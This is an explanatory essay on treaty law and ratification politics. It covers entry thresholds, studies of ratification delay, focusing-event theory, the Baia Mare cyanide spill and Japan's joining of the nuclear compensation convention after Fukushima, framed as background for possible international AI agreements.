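# How serious incidents lead states to ratify dormant treaties, and whether this could happen with AI agreements

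## How a treaty can be signed and still not bind anyone

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments usually commit to one in two stages. They sign an agreed text, and later, after whatever approval its constitution requires, each state ratifies it, which means it formally consents to be bound. Years can pass between the two stages, and some treaties never complete the second. "Dormant treaty" is a descriptive term, with no legal standing, for an agreed treaty that has stalled, either because too few states have ratified it or because a state whose participation matters has not joined.

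States start ratifying some dormant treaties again after a disaster, an attack or a scandal. Whether an incident involving artificial intelligence (AI) could lead them to ratify an international AI agreement depends partly on why treaties stall, and many of the causes are procedural.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a United Nations treaty, sets out the basic procedural rules for making treaties. A conference in Vienna adopted the text in May 1969, but it entered into force only in January 1980, when it became binding on the states that had consented to it.

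### From adoption to entry into force

The states negotiating a treaty first adopt its text, either by unanimous consent or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting. Under article 10, they then authenticate the text, often by signing it, which fixes the wording that states can later consent to.

Under article 12, a signature can bind a state outright if the treaty provides for that or the negotiators agreed on it. In a 2003 handbook on the final clauses of treaties, the United Nations calls this definitive signature and describes it as common between two states but rare in modern multilateral treaties. Most multilateral treaties use simple signature, which is subject to ratification under article 14 and expresses an intention to take that step later. The delay between signature and ratification is meant to give a government time to win approval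 at home and pass any laws it will need before it takes on international obligations.

Some constitutions let the executive approve a treaty alone, while others require a vote in one or both chambers of the legislature, and a few require a supermajority. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines ratification as the international act by which a state establishes its consent towards other states. The legislative vote comes before that act, although newspapers often call the vote itself ratification. In the United States, for example, a treaty still has to be ratified after the Senate approves it.

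The state then deposits its instrument of ratification, a formal document, with the treaty's depositary, which for large treaties is usually an international organisation or the UN Secretary-General. According to the International Labour Organization's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, the depositary checks that the papers meet the formal requirements and notifies the other states. The state's consent normally takes legal effect on deposit (article 16). "Acceptance" and "approval" are other names for ratification. A state that never signed can often give the same consent by accession (article 15), which takes a single deposit.

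Even after ratifying, a state may owe nothing under the treaty's main provisions. Under article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty enters into force when and how its text provides. If the text has no such provision, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Until the treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it is a "contracting State". It becomes a "party" only when the treaty is in force for it, and only parties have the duty under article 26 to perform it. Thirty states can therefore ratify a treaty without any of them being bound by its main provisions. But the clauses on ratification, the depositary and entry into force apply from the day of adoption, since otherwise there would be no rules for counting the ratifications.

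### What states owe in the meantime

A state that signs a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its "object and purpose", under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state would breach this duty if, for example, it signed a treaty to return a collection of artefacts and then sold them, making it impossible to comply later. But the duty is much narrower than compliance with the treaty itself. Almost a hundred states signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after negotiators finished it in 1997. The political scientists Haftel and Thompson (2011) point out in *Delayed Ratification* that its emissions targets bound none of them until 2005.

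A signatory's duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. On this point, the United Nations handbook cites the notices that the United States and Israel sent to the depositary about the statute of the International Criminal Court. A state that has ratified owes the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The convention does not say how many years would count as undue delay. On the wording alone, a state that ratified a treaty decades ago could argue that even this limited obligation has lapsed, while a state that only signed would still have to make clear that it does not intend to join.

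States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this for all or part of a treaty, if the treaty provides for it or the states agree to it in some other way. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that works on codifying international law, treats provisional application as a source of binding obligations, which states must perform in good faith. Provisional application suits urgent matters; the European Union and the United Kingdom applied their post-Brexit trade agreement this way from January to April 2021. Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the convention banning chemical weapons, and no party objected, although the convention has no clause on provisional application.

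A state can leave a treaty it applies provisionally more easily than one in force. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, it only has to give notice that it does not intend to become a party. Provisional application can also last a long time. The International Law Commission mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that governments kept applying by extending their provisional application. Still, the commission insists that provisional application is not a substitute for entry into force or a way to bypass a national parliament.

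### Who can block a treaty

A treaty's entry threshold is the number or kind of ratifications it needs to enter into force. When negotiators set this threshold, they also decide which states can block the treaty by not ratifying it.

The simplest threshold is a set number of ratifications. The number can be very low. The ILO's *Final provisions of Conventions* gives two as the standard for labour conventions, while the Vienna Convention itself required 35. A weighted threshold also requires the ratifying states to hold a certain share of something relevant to the treaty, such as ship tonnage, emissions or, for the nuclear compensation convention, reactor capacity. A third design lists specific states that must ratify, as the nuclear test ban treaty does.

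An invented case shows the difference. Ten states, A to J, account for all the world's shipping and agree on a treaty about lost containers. A has 40% of the shipping, B 20%, C 10%, D 8%, E 6%, F 5%, G 4%, H 3%, and I and J 2% each. J is tiny but controls a strait.

| Entry threshold | States that can block it alone | Smallest share of shipping covered at entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Any six states | None | 22% |
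| Six states with at least 65% of shipping | A | 65% |
| A, B and J, by name | A, B and J | 62% |
| All ten states | Every one of them | 100% |

Under the plain count, it takes five states to block the treaty, but the six smallest could bring it into force among themselves, with 78% of shipping outside it. The weighted threshold of 65% prevents that, but it gives A a veto, because the other nine states together have only 60%. B has no veto at that threshold, but would gain one if the negotiators raised it to 85%, because the other nine states would have only 80% without B. Naming the states that must ratify gives J, with 2% of shipping, as much power to block the treaty as A.

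A pivotal state is one whose ratification completes the threshold, or without which the threshold cannot be met. Under the plain count, the pivotal state is whichever ratifies sixth, so an incident that persuades any one of several waiting governments could be enough to bring the treaty into force. Under the weighted threshold, an incident could persuade all nine other states to ratify, and the treaty would still not enter into force without the pivotal state.

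### Not in force, or in force without a state that matters

A treaty can be dormant in two ways, and an incident would have to change something different in each case. In the first, the treaty has not met its threshold for entering into force, so it binds no one. The 1986 companion to the Vienna Convention, which covers treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the International Law Commission completed its guide 35 years later.

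In the other case, the treaty is in force and binds its parties, but a state whose conduct matters a good deal to the problem has stayed outside. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the standard example, because the United States has never joined. Since the treaty is already in force, only the outside state's decision to join would end the dormancy, however many other states ratify.

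A treaty that has not taken effect can later do so without some of the states that matter. The Kyoto Protocol spent about seven years short of its ratification threshold, then entered into force without the United States. Which absent states matter is a judgement that depends on the treaty's subject. A shipping treaty, for example, loses very little if a landlocked country stays out.

### Why governments sign and then wait

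In one of the larger statistical studies of the delay, Haftel and Thompson examined 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed by 176 states between 1959 and 2007. In each treaty, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. The treaties have similar content, so differences in delay should depend more on the countries than on the texts. For each treaty, they measured the months from signature to entry into force, which requires both countries to ratify.

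By 2007, 2,030 of the treaties, close to 80%, were in force, and more than 90% of those had entered into force within five years. Of the 565 still pending, only about 40% were less than five years old. About 340 treaties had therefore been pending for more than five years, while at most about 200 had entered into force after that long, so most treaties that were not in force within five years were still pending in 2007. The most extreme case was a treaty between France and Chad, signed in 1960 and still pending 47 years later.

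The main explanation Haftel and Thompson tested was the formal difficulty of approval. They scored countries from zero to three: zero if the executive needs no legislative vote (as in Israel), one if it needs a majority in a single chamber (Greece), two if it needs majorities in both (Argentina), and three if the constitution requires a supermajority (the United States). They assumed that the partner with the harder procedure determines how quickly a treaty takes effect. Their model predicted that almost all treaties with a score of zero would be in force within five years, compared with about half of those with a score of two. Broader political constraints, such as courts and coalition partners that can block a policy, also slowed treaties down, but by less.

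The study's data show when each treaty entered into force but not when each partner ratified it, so the assumption about the slower partner is untested. Because the treaties are bilateral, the study also doesn't show how states decide whether to ratify when dozens of them are watching one another.

*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, on average 1.8 years after signing, and Senate approval took another two years on average. The longest waits were 43 years for a treaty to be sent to the Senate and 41 years for it to be approved. About three-quarters of the signed treaties were ratified.

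Opposition accounts for some of the failures, but Kelley and Pevehouse were more interested in treaties that stalled despite having enough support. They argue that treaties compete with domestic bills for scarce Senate time. Voters rarely reward anyone for a treaty, and a handful of opponents can prolong debate enough to crowd out domestic bills. Several results fit this explanation. Treaties that needed implementing laws took about 40% longer in the Senate. Presidents whose parties held more seats in Congress were slower to send treaties over, which makes sense if a strong president has more valuable uses for Senate time. If votes were the obstacle, these presidents should have been faster. Approval was also slower in years without a presidential election, when there is more domestic law to pass. Election years in which a president was leaving office looked no different from those in which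 one was seeking re-election, which suggests that departing presidents' attention to their legacies doesn't explain the pattern.

The Law of the Sea convention went to the Senate in 1994. As of 2015, every president since then had listed it as a priority, and at times more than two-thirds of senators had supported it. To get a treaty in that position ratified, an incident would need to convince senators that the treaty was worth a week of the Senate's time, but it would not need to change many minds about the treaty itself.

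Organised opponents are harder to overcome. After the United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, the US Senate quickly approved it, but the Russian parliament did not approve it, and the oil lobby was a prominent opponent. Haftel and Thompson report that the treaty was still unratified almost twenty years later. A conflict with existing law can also hold up ratification, even when a government badly wants the treaty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States pressed other countries to create and ratify an ILO convention on identity documents for seafarers, and its delegation voted for the text in 2003. The convention then stalled in the Senate. According to Kelley and Pevehouse, this was apparently because a visa provision conflicted with US immigration law.

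Public opinion is a weak guide to whether a state will ratify a treaty. Canada ratified the North American Free Trade Agreement although it was unpopular with Canadians, and Australia held back from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol although most Australians supported it. Both examples come from Lantis's 2009 book, which compares cases in Europe, Australia and North America and concludes that international norms and the strategies of presidents and prime ministers do much to shape the outcome. The dissertation *Wait 'til next year?*, which studied delays in ratifying the Law of the Sea convention and its implementing treaties, puts more weight on the strategic behaviour of legislatures and finds that earlier work overrated the influence of leaders. Both may well be right about their own cases, since a leader's freedom to act depends on how much parliamentary approval the constitution requires.

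Some governments are in no hurry to ratify a treaty because signing it has already given them what they wanted. Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s and had ratified none of them when Haftel and Thompson wrote. They report that an important motive for signing was to shift the domestic debate in favour of foreign investment. They also suggest, but did not test, that a leader might sign a multilateral treaty expecting too few other states to ratify it, and so take credit for signing without being blamed for the treaty's failure.

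They also suggest that states sometimes delay in order to bargain with those that have already ratified, as happened in the climate negotiations. This works only for a state whose absence matters to the others. In the invented shipping treaty, A could hold out for a concession under the weighted threshold, but if J tried this under the plain count, the other nine would go ahead without it.

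## What makes a ratification incident-driven

An incident is a sudden, dated event with recognised harm or danger, such as a reactor accident or a hijacking. Calling a ratification incident-driven is a counterfactual claim that, without the incident, the state would have ratified much later or not at all.

When people say that a disaster "led to" a ratification, they can mean three things. Suppose a dam bursts, and a year later a government ratifies an old treaty on dam safety. If the government would otherwise have left the treaty alone, the disaster caused the ratification. If it had planned to ratify ten years later and hurried because of the dam, the disaster brought the ratification forward. If parliament had already scheduled the vote and the minister mentioned the dam because it made a good argument, the disaster was only the public reason, and the ratification was not incident-driven.

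"Much later" has no exact boundary. Kelley and Pevehouse found delays of several years for US treaties, so nobody could detect whether an incident had sped up ratification by a few months, though a speed-up of ten years would stand out.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Most of the theory about disasters and political change concerns domestic law. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his model as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policies already worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and the balance of parties. A disaster draws attention to a problem. If a suitable policy exists and the politics are favourable, a policy window opens, which is a limited period when the government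 gives the problem priority. Kingdon writes that people who miss the window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in Maricopa's textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*).

Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, defined the idea more narrowly in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals possible harm to one, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He included "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

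The two accounts differ slightly on timing. Kingdon's implies a burst of activity soon after the incident and then very little until the next one. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, looks for effects in the two years after an event, though he says some fade much sooner and others last much longer. He stresses that an event may change nothing, and argues that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves.

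An incident can cause a ratification, much as it can break a political deadlock, or bring one forward, much as it can speed up an existing trend. In a domestic example of a broken deadlock, DeLeo and colleagues recount how the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long stalemate in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The USA Patriot Act shows how much a ready-made policy matters. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, and Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years.

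A dormant treaty is also a ready-made policy, because states have already agreed on its text. But ratification is slow, and public attention is brief. In the United States, support for stricter gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but the Maricopa chapter reports that public interest generally fades within a month. An incident should therefore help most when a treaty is already before parliament. If the government has not yet submitted the treaty, the date of submission may be a better sign of the incident's influence than the date of ratification, which could come years after public interest has faded.

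### New treaties written after a disaster

Governments also respond to disasters by writing new treaties, which is different from ratifying dormant ones. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a special session that September and adopted a convention obliging states to report nuclear accidents that could send radioactive material across a border. The IAEA's circular, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), records that three states consented to be bound on 26 September, the day the convention was adopted. The convention needed only three, and it entered into force thirty days later, on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

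The accident very probably caused this treaty, but it did not revive a dormant one, since there was no stalled text that governments had signed and then waited to ratify. Chernobyl is good evidence that states can agree quickly after a disaster when the obligation is modest and the treaty needs few ratifications to enter into force. It is much weaker evidence that a disaster can persuade a government to ratify a treaty it has already left unratified for ten years.

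A treaty can also enter into force quickly without every state ratifying it quickly. Ireland deposited its ratification on 13 September 1991, almost five years after the convention's adoption, according to the Irish Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1991).

Some treaties that states write after a disaster also become dormant. In November 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse in Switzerland sent a toxic red plume 70 km long down the Rhine. EECentre, an online centre for environmental emergencies, describes the UN convention on cross-border industrial accidents as a response to that spill. Governments signed the convention in March 1992, but it did not enter into force until April 2000.

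### Four ways to test the claim

The simplest test is to compare the date on which a state deposited its ratification with the date of the incident. If the deposit came first, the incident cannot have caused it. If the deposit came only days or weeks after the incident, it is still doubtful in most countries that the incident was the cause, because parliament had probably already voted. Even a later deposit is weak evidence, since something else could have prompted the ratification in the same months.

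A second test is whether states ratified faster after the incident than before it. If three states a year were joining a treaty beforehand and three a year joined afterwards, the incident probably made no difference. This check helps avoid crediting an accident with a change that was already under way. For example, Birkland cites research by Baumgartner and Jones, who found that new civilian reactors were effectively no longer an option in the United States by 1974. Many people nonetheless believe that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 ended the growth of nuclear power there.

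Parliamentary papers provide a third kind of evidence, because governments usually explain to legislators why they want to ratify. A mention of the incident is weak evidence, since a minister has good reason to cite a disaster in support of a treaty the government wanted anyway. Birkland argues that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them whatever meaning suits its aims. Papers showing that the government changed its mind are stronger evidence, such as a refusal to ratify the year before the incident and a bill the year after. If the papers show that the government already planned to ratify before the incident and kept to the same timetable afterwards, the incident probably supplied only the public reason.

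The last test is which states ratified. A state that suffered the harm, or that has the same kind of dam or reactor, has more reason to react than a distant one. If the exposed states ratify faster and the others do not, the incident explains the ratifications better than a general trend does. This test is imperfect because governments can draw opposite lessons from one event, as they did about nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

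### A hazard model with an incident term

Statisticians combine the tests of date, rate and exposure in a hazard model, also known as an event-history or survival model. The hazard is the probability that a state ratifies in a given year if it has not already done so. A simple version is:

h(i, t) = h₀(t) × exp(β·x(i) + γ·D(i, t))

Here h(i, t) is the hazard for state i when the treaty is t years old. The baseline hazard, h₀(t), usually falls as a treaty ages, as it did for Haftel and Thompson's investment treaties. The term x(i) stands for features of the state, such as how many legislative votes it needs, and β measures their effect. D(i, t) equals 1 during the policy window after an incident that concerns the state, and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is exp(γ), the factor by which the incident multiplies the yearly chance of ratification. If it equals 1, the incident had no effect,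 even if ministers cited it.

Suppose that 40 states have not ratified a treaty and that each has a 5% chance of doing so in any year. An incident multiplies that chance by four, to 20%, for two years. On average, 8 states ratify in the first year and 6.4 of the remaining 32 ratify in the second, for a total of about 14. Without the incident, the total would have been about 4. Suppose a second treaty is properly dormant, with a yearly chance of 0.5%, and an incident also raises that to 20% for two years. In both cases, the chance then returns to its old level.

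| Average number of the 40 states that have ratified | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow treaty (5% a year), no incident | 4 | 16 | 26 |
| Slow treaty, with incident | 14 | 23 | 30 |
| Dormant treaty (0.5% a year), no incident | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Dormant treaty, with incident | 14 | 15 | 17 |

Two years after the incident, each treaty has 14 new ratifications. For the slow treaty, that is 10 more than it would have had without the incident, but the gap shrinks to 4 over twenty years because the incident mainly brought forward ratifications that would have happened eventually. For the dormant treaty, the gap shrinks only from 14 to 13, so the incident caused nearly all of the new ratifications. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the earlier rate of ratification as well as the size of the burst.

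The model gives averages and cannot classify individual states. About 4 of the 14 states that ratified the slow treaty would have done so in those two years anyway, but the model can't be used to identify which ones. For a treaty that depends on one state, parliamentary papers may therefore be more useful than any regression.

The estimate can also go wrong. If an incident affects every state at once, D switches on for all of them, and γ will include the effects of anything else that happened in those years, such as a summit or a change in trade rules. Comparing exposed states with unexposed ones helps, but governments watch one another, so a ratification by an exposed state may prompt others to follow. The on-off term also assumes that each incident acts alone. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan, who found that windows for policy change tend to open through experience accumulated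 over several events rather than through one-off events.

### The Baia Mare spill

On 30 January 2000, a dam at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare in Romania broke and released cyanide-contaminated water, which flowed through Hungary into the Danube. The industrial accidents convention that followed the Sandoz fire entered into force on 19 April, eleven weeks after the spill. The spill was exactly the kind of accident the convention covers, and at first sight the timing also suggests that it led states to ratify.

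The convention took effect ninety days after the sixteenth state ratified or acceded. According to the entry for the *Convention on the Transboundary Effect of Industrial Accidents* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Croatia made the sixteenth deposit on 20 January 2000, ten days before the dam broke. That deposit fixed the date of entry into force, so the spill did not affect it.

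The spill could still have persuaded more states to join afterwards. The dates in Verdragenbank give these totals, leaving out the European Union's own ratification:

| Two years ending 30 January | States that joined |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 |
| 2000 (just before the spill) | 7 |
| 2002 (just after the spill) | 6 |
| 2004 | 8 |

Whether the spill appears to have led more states to join depends on the baseline. An average of two states a year joined between the signing in 1992 and the spill, compared with three a year in the two years after it, an increase of half. But the pace had already picked up before the spill, and the share of remaining states that joined was almost the same in the two years before it as in the two years after. Of the 44 states that have signed or joined the convention, 35 had not yet joined in January 1998, and 7 of those (20%) joined in the next two years. On the day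 of the spill, 28 had not yet joined, and 6 of those (21%) did so in the next two years.

The spill did not prompt quick ratification by the states most closely involved either. Hungary had already ratified in June 1994, before the spill. Romania, where the spill happened, acceded more than three years afterwards, in May 2003. Serbia, further down the Danube, acceded in 2009.

Romania's accession could be a slow response to Baia Mare, since three years is not long for a government to join a treaty it has to take up from the beginning. But preparation for European Union membership could also explain it. Of the 17 states that joined the convention between the spill and the end of 2005, nine, including Romania, entered the EU in 2004 or 2007. The EU was already a party to the convention and had noted when ratifying it that its own rules on major accidents covered the same matters. Candidate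 countries had to adopt those rules anyway, so joining the convention would have taken little extra work. Romania's parliamentary papers might show whether the spill mattered as well.

### What statistical studies have found

Researchers have often used event-history models to study ratification, but mostly to measure the influence of lasting conditions. No published study appears to have used one to estimate the effect of a specific disaster or attack on ratification.

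The nearest work concerns terrorism. In *Needs or Symbols?*, Milton, Jadoon and Warner (2021) compiled states' accessions to 19 UN counterterrorism treaties between 1970 and 2016. They expected the terrorist threat a state faces to create pressure from audiences at home and abroad, and tested whether states respond by joining treaties to get outside help against terrorism or to show that they take the problem seriously. Their results suggest that signalling is the more likely motive. If so, an attack could plausibly speed up ratification, since joining an existing treaty is a visible and fairly quick step. But a continuing threat differs from a single incident, and the study's comparison of motives doesn't provide an estimate of exp(γ).

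Evidence from domestic policy gives reason to doubt that disasters usually lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* followed 85 countries over eight years and compared the natural hazards each one experienced with changes in its policies for reducing disaster risk. Neither the number of events nor their severity, measured by deaths, economic losses and people affected, was generally associated with better policy. This held after controlling for income, the type of hazard and the initial quality of each country's policy. However, a weak average can conceal a few large effects, and floods may affect policy differently from nuclear accidents or hijackings.

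### The bias in studying only treaties that moved

Histories of treaties tend to describe the ones that entered into force. If a disaster happened shortly before, it is easy to present it as the turning point, so a collection of these histories can make incidents seem far more influential than they are.

Suppose 100 dormant treaties each have a 10% chance of being ratified in any two-year period, a serious accident occurs in each treaty's subject area, and accidents have no effect on ratification. About ten of the treaties will still be ratified within two years. A historian who writes about only those ten will find an accident before every ratification. If accidents tripled the chance of ratification, about 30 treaties would be ratified, but each case would read much like the original ten. The historian could distinguish the two situations only by also counting the treaties that were not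 ratified.

Shipping, chemicals and aviation have accidents so often that a historian looking for the cause of a ratification can usually find an accident in the two years before it, whether or not it influenced the decision. The idea of a focusing event can also become circular. Birkland concedes that his theory works only in retrospect, because researchers learn how much attention an event drew by observing its effects. If they then reserve the term for events that changed policy, the claim that focusing events change policy becomes true by definition. His measures of deaths, damage and the number of people at risk avoid that problem, since a researcher can record them without knowing what governments did next.

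A fair test would start with incidents chosen by size and track the related treaties, whether or not anything happened to them. It would also include dormant treaties that had no incident, to show how often treaties advance without one. A list made instead from treaties that entered into force within three months of a relevant disaster would include the industrial accidents convention, and so would count Baia Mare as an incident that led to ratification.

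## Entry thresholds that a few states can complete: nuclear liability and tanker pollution

The Baia Mare spill came too late to bring the industrial accidents convention into force, but two other stalled treaties, both with weighted entry thresholds, gained the ratifications they needed after accidents. A convention on compensation for nuclear accidents had been open for signature for more than thirteen years when reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station melted down in March 2011. Japan had not signed it. The convention entered into force in April 2015 because Japan joined. The other treaty, on pollution from ships, stalled in the 1970s. Governments changed its terms after a run of tanker accidents, and only then did enough of them ratify it.

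### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The Chernobyl accident was the original reason for the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which a diplomatic conference adopted on 12 September 1997. The IAEA's *Japan Joins the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2015) describes the convention as part of an effort to modernise liability rules in light of the accident. Eleven years passed between the accident and the convention's adoption, and almost eighteen more before it took effect.

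The convention, published in the IAEA circular *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998), sets rules on who is liable, which courts decide, and where the money comes from. Under the annex, which sets the standard for states outside the two older liability treaties, victims have to prove only that a nuclear accident caused their losses, not that anybody was careless. The annex makes an exception for war and, unless national law provides otherwise, for "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", which could matter a great deal when an accident begins with an earthquake.

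Only the operator of the plant is liable, a rule lawyers call channelling. Suppose a contractor installs a filter at a damaged reactor, the filter fails, and radioactive water reaches a fishing ground. Under ordinary law the fishermen could sue the contractor, the maker of the filter and the operator, but channelling lets them sue only the operator. The annex also accepts national laws that leave other companies liable, as long as those laws were in place by January 1995 and require someone to cover the other companies' costs. That clause fits the United States' system.

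The convention also limits claims to one country's courts, normally those of the party where the accident happens. Matthews and Kuyler (2015), in *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Enters into Force*, explain that if a company sells reactors or services abroad and an accident happens in another party's territory, victims can sue the company only there, not in its home country. Both are lawyers who represent the nuclear industry, and their clients care most about this part of the treaty because a US contractor might tolerate a lawsuit in Japan, but would face a much larger financial risk before an American jury.

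The compensation comes in two tiers. The state where the accident happens must make sure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDR) are available. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and 300 million of them were worth about $422 million in May 2015. If the damage exceeds that amount, the parties pay into a shared fund. Each owes 300 SDR for every unit of its reactor capacity, and the parties together add another 10%, divided according to their contributions to the UN budget.

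Once Japan had joined, the parties had about 440,000 units of nuclear capacity. Without a cap, they would contribute 132 million SDR for capacity and 13 million for the extra 10%, a total of 145 million SDR (about $200 million). The actual sum would be lower, because the convention caps each state's payment for an accident elsewhere at its UN percentage plus eight points. The United States, which pays 22% of the UN budget, would owe at most 30% of the fund for an accident in Japan, although it had about two-thirds of the parties' capacity. The IAEA explains that the cap protects states with many reactors while the treaty has few members, and phases out as the members' total capacity grows. Otherwise, the first large nuclear states to ratify would have carried most of the cost.

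### Why the United States was not enough

The convention needed ratification by at least five states with at least 400,000 units of installed nuclear capacity between them, and would enter into force ninety days after they had met both conditions. One unit is one megawatt of thermal power, meaning the heat a reactor produces, which is about three times the electricity it delivers. A large power reactor therefore counts for around 3,000 units, and the threshold corresponds to roughly 130 of them. (An AI treaty could count computing power in the same way.)

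No country has 130 reactors. The United States has the largest fleet, with about a hundred, and Congress passed the law implementing the convention in 2007. The other early members added little capacity. In November 2013, only the United States, Romania, Morocco and Argentina had ratified, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2013). The United Arab Emirates ratified before January 2015, bringing the total to the required five states, but it had no reactor in operation yet, so the capacity was almost unchanged. Morocco had no nuclear power station either, and Argentina and Romania had only a handful of reactors between them.

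The figures below come from the *Statement by Foreign Press Secretary Yasuhisa Kawamura on the Entry into Force* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2015).

| | States | Units of capacity (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 5 | 400,000 |
| Argentina, Morocco, Romania, United Arab Emirates, United States | 5 | 300,000 |
| The same five with Japan | 6 | 440,000 |

The five states were about 100,000 units short of the threshold, and Japan added 140,000. Matthews and Kuyler give a total of 450,000 with Japan, which differs from these figures but still meets the threshold. Japan's reactors counted even though nearly all of them stood idle after Fukushima, because the convention counts authorised thermal power and stops counting a reactor only when its operator has permanently removed the fuel.

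Japan was the pivotal state as long as the other big nuclear countries stayed out of the treaty, as they have ever since. It had no formal veto, because the world's reactors came to more than a million units and other combinations of countries could have reached 400,000. But France was the only other country outside the treaty with enough reactors to close the gap alone, and it had not signed. Neither had Russia, China or South Korea. Canada and India had signed, but together they had well under 100,000 units.

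The order of the ratifications also mattered. If Fukushima had happened before the United States joined, Japan's ratification would have brought the total to about 150,000 units, and the treaty would have stayed dormant. One more ratification was enough after the accident because the United States, which contributed many more units than Japan, had already ratified for its own reasons.

### Why Japan joined

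Japan signed the convention and deposited its instrument of acceptance on 15 January 2015. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Mitsuru Kitano, gave Fukushima as a reason, saying that a country which had been through the accident had a responsibility to help build a global liability system (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Ambassador Kitano signs the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*, 2015). In its statement, the foreign ministry cited the IAEA's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which member states adopted after Fukushima and which calls for such a system.

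Diplomats would probably have said something like this whatever the real reason was. Insurance Journal's *Japan Reported Ready to Join Compensation Pact for Nuclear Victims* (2012), published less than a year after the accident, provides better evidence. It relays a report in the Asahi, a Japanese daily, that the government had decided to join because of Fukushima. The newspaper said the government had previously resisted on the grounds that nuclear accidents were highly unlikely in Japan. If that is right, the accident disproved the government's specific argument against the treaty, which suggests that Fukushima was a cause of the decision and not just the public reason for it. This evidence rests on one newspaper's account, and supporting Japanese cabinet or parliamentary papers would strengthen it.

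The dates fit this explanation, but the process was slow. The Asahi expected Japan to sign in the fiscal year beginning in April 2012. In November 2013 the foreign minister, Fumio Kishida, was still saying that a bill could go to parliament early the next year. The deposit came three years and ten months after the accident, outside the two years in which Birkland looks for the effects of a focusing event. But the reported decision came within the first year, so a researcher who had only the deposit date would probably underestimate the accident's influence.

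The compensation fund itself seems an unlikely motive. It could not help the victims of 2011, since treaties do not normally apply to events before they enter into force. It would also be tiny compared with the cost of a disaster on that scale. In December 2016 the Japanese government estimated that dismantling the wrecked plant would cost ¥8 trillion, or about $70 billion, according to The Japan Times' *Fukushima's ¥8 trillion cleanup leaves foreign firms cold* (2016). The convention's minimum national amount and shared fund together come to less than 1% of that figure, though they would pay for different things, since the convention doesn't cover damage to the plant itself. Half of the fund is also reserved for victims abroad unless the state where the accident happens has guaranteed at least 600 million SDR of its own.

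Channelling offered Japan a more immediate benefit. In 2013, Fukushima's operator, Tepco, was struggling with contaminated water, and some of the companies with relevant experience were American. That November, Ernest Moniz, then US energy secretary, said that a firm such as Kurion, a Californian company with a method for removing radioactive tritium from water, could bring its technology to the site under the convention. Liability would rest with Tepco, according to Carrier Management. Japan's foreign ministry also said that joining would encourage experienced US companies to help with the clean-up. Japanese law had already placed liability on the operator for decades, so the main benefit for an American contractor was that victims could not sue it in the United States if something went wrong at Fukushima.

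Foreign firms got less of the work than this argument implied. The Japan Times reported in 2016 that they were getting little of it, and that most contracts went to the Japanese companies that had built the country's nuclear plants. More recently, the US International Trade Administration's *Japan Country Commercial Guide* says that American companies are not typically primary contractors in Japanese decommissioning, although several have signed or are negotiating contracts with Japan's large nuclear engineering firms. This outcome is weak evidence of what the government expected in 2013. The government may well have hoped for foreign help, or wanted to be seen removing a barrier to it, and then left the contracts to Tepco and its usual suppliers.

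American encouragement was also a factor. The United States wanted the treaty in force, partly to help its own exporters, and in August 2013 it agreed with France to press other countries to join the existing liability conventions. When Japan ratified, Moniz mentioned the Fukushima clean-up as one of the projects that would benefit, in the US Department of Energy's *Japanese Ratify Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* (2015). But the United States had been committed to the treaty since at least 2007, and Japan had still not joined when the accident happened four years later. Pressure that began before the accident cannot by itself explain why Japan changed its position afterwards. At most, the accident made Japan more receptive to that pressure.

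The US law is less favourable to American suppliers than the treaty is. It requires them, rather than taxpayers, to cover the US contribution to the fund after most foreign accidents. No other party charges its suppliers in this way, and Matthews and Kuyler argue that the rule undercuts one of the purposes of joining.

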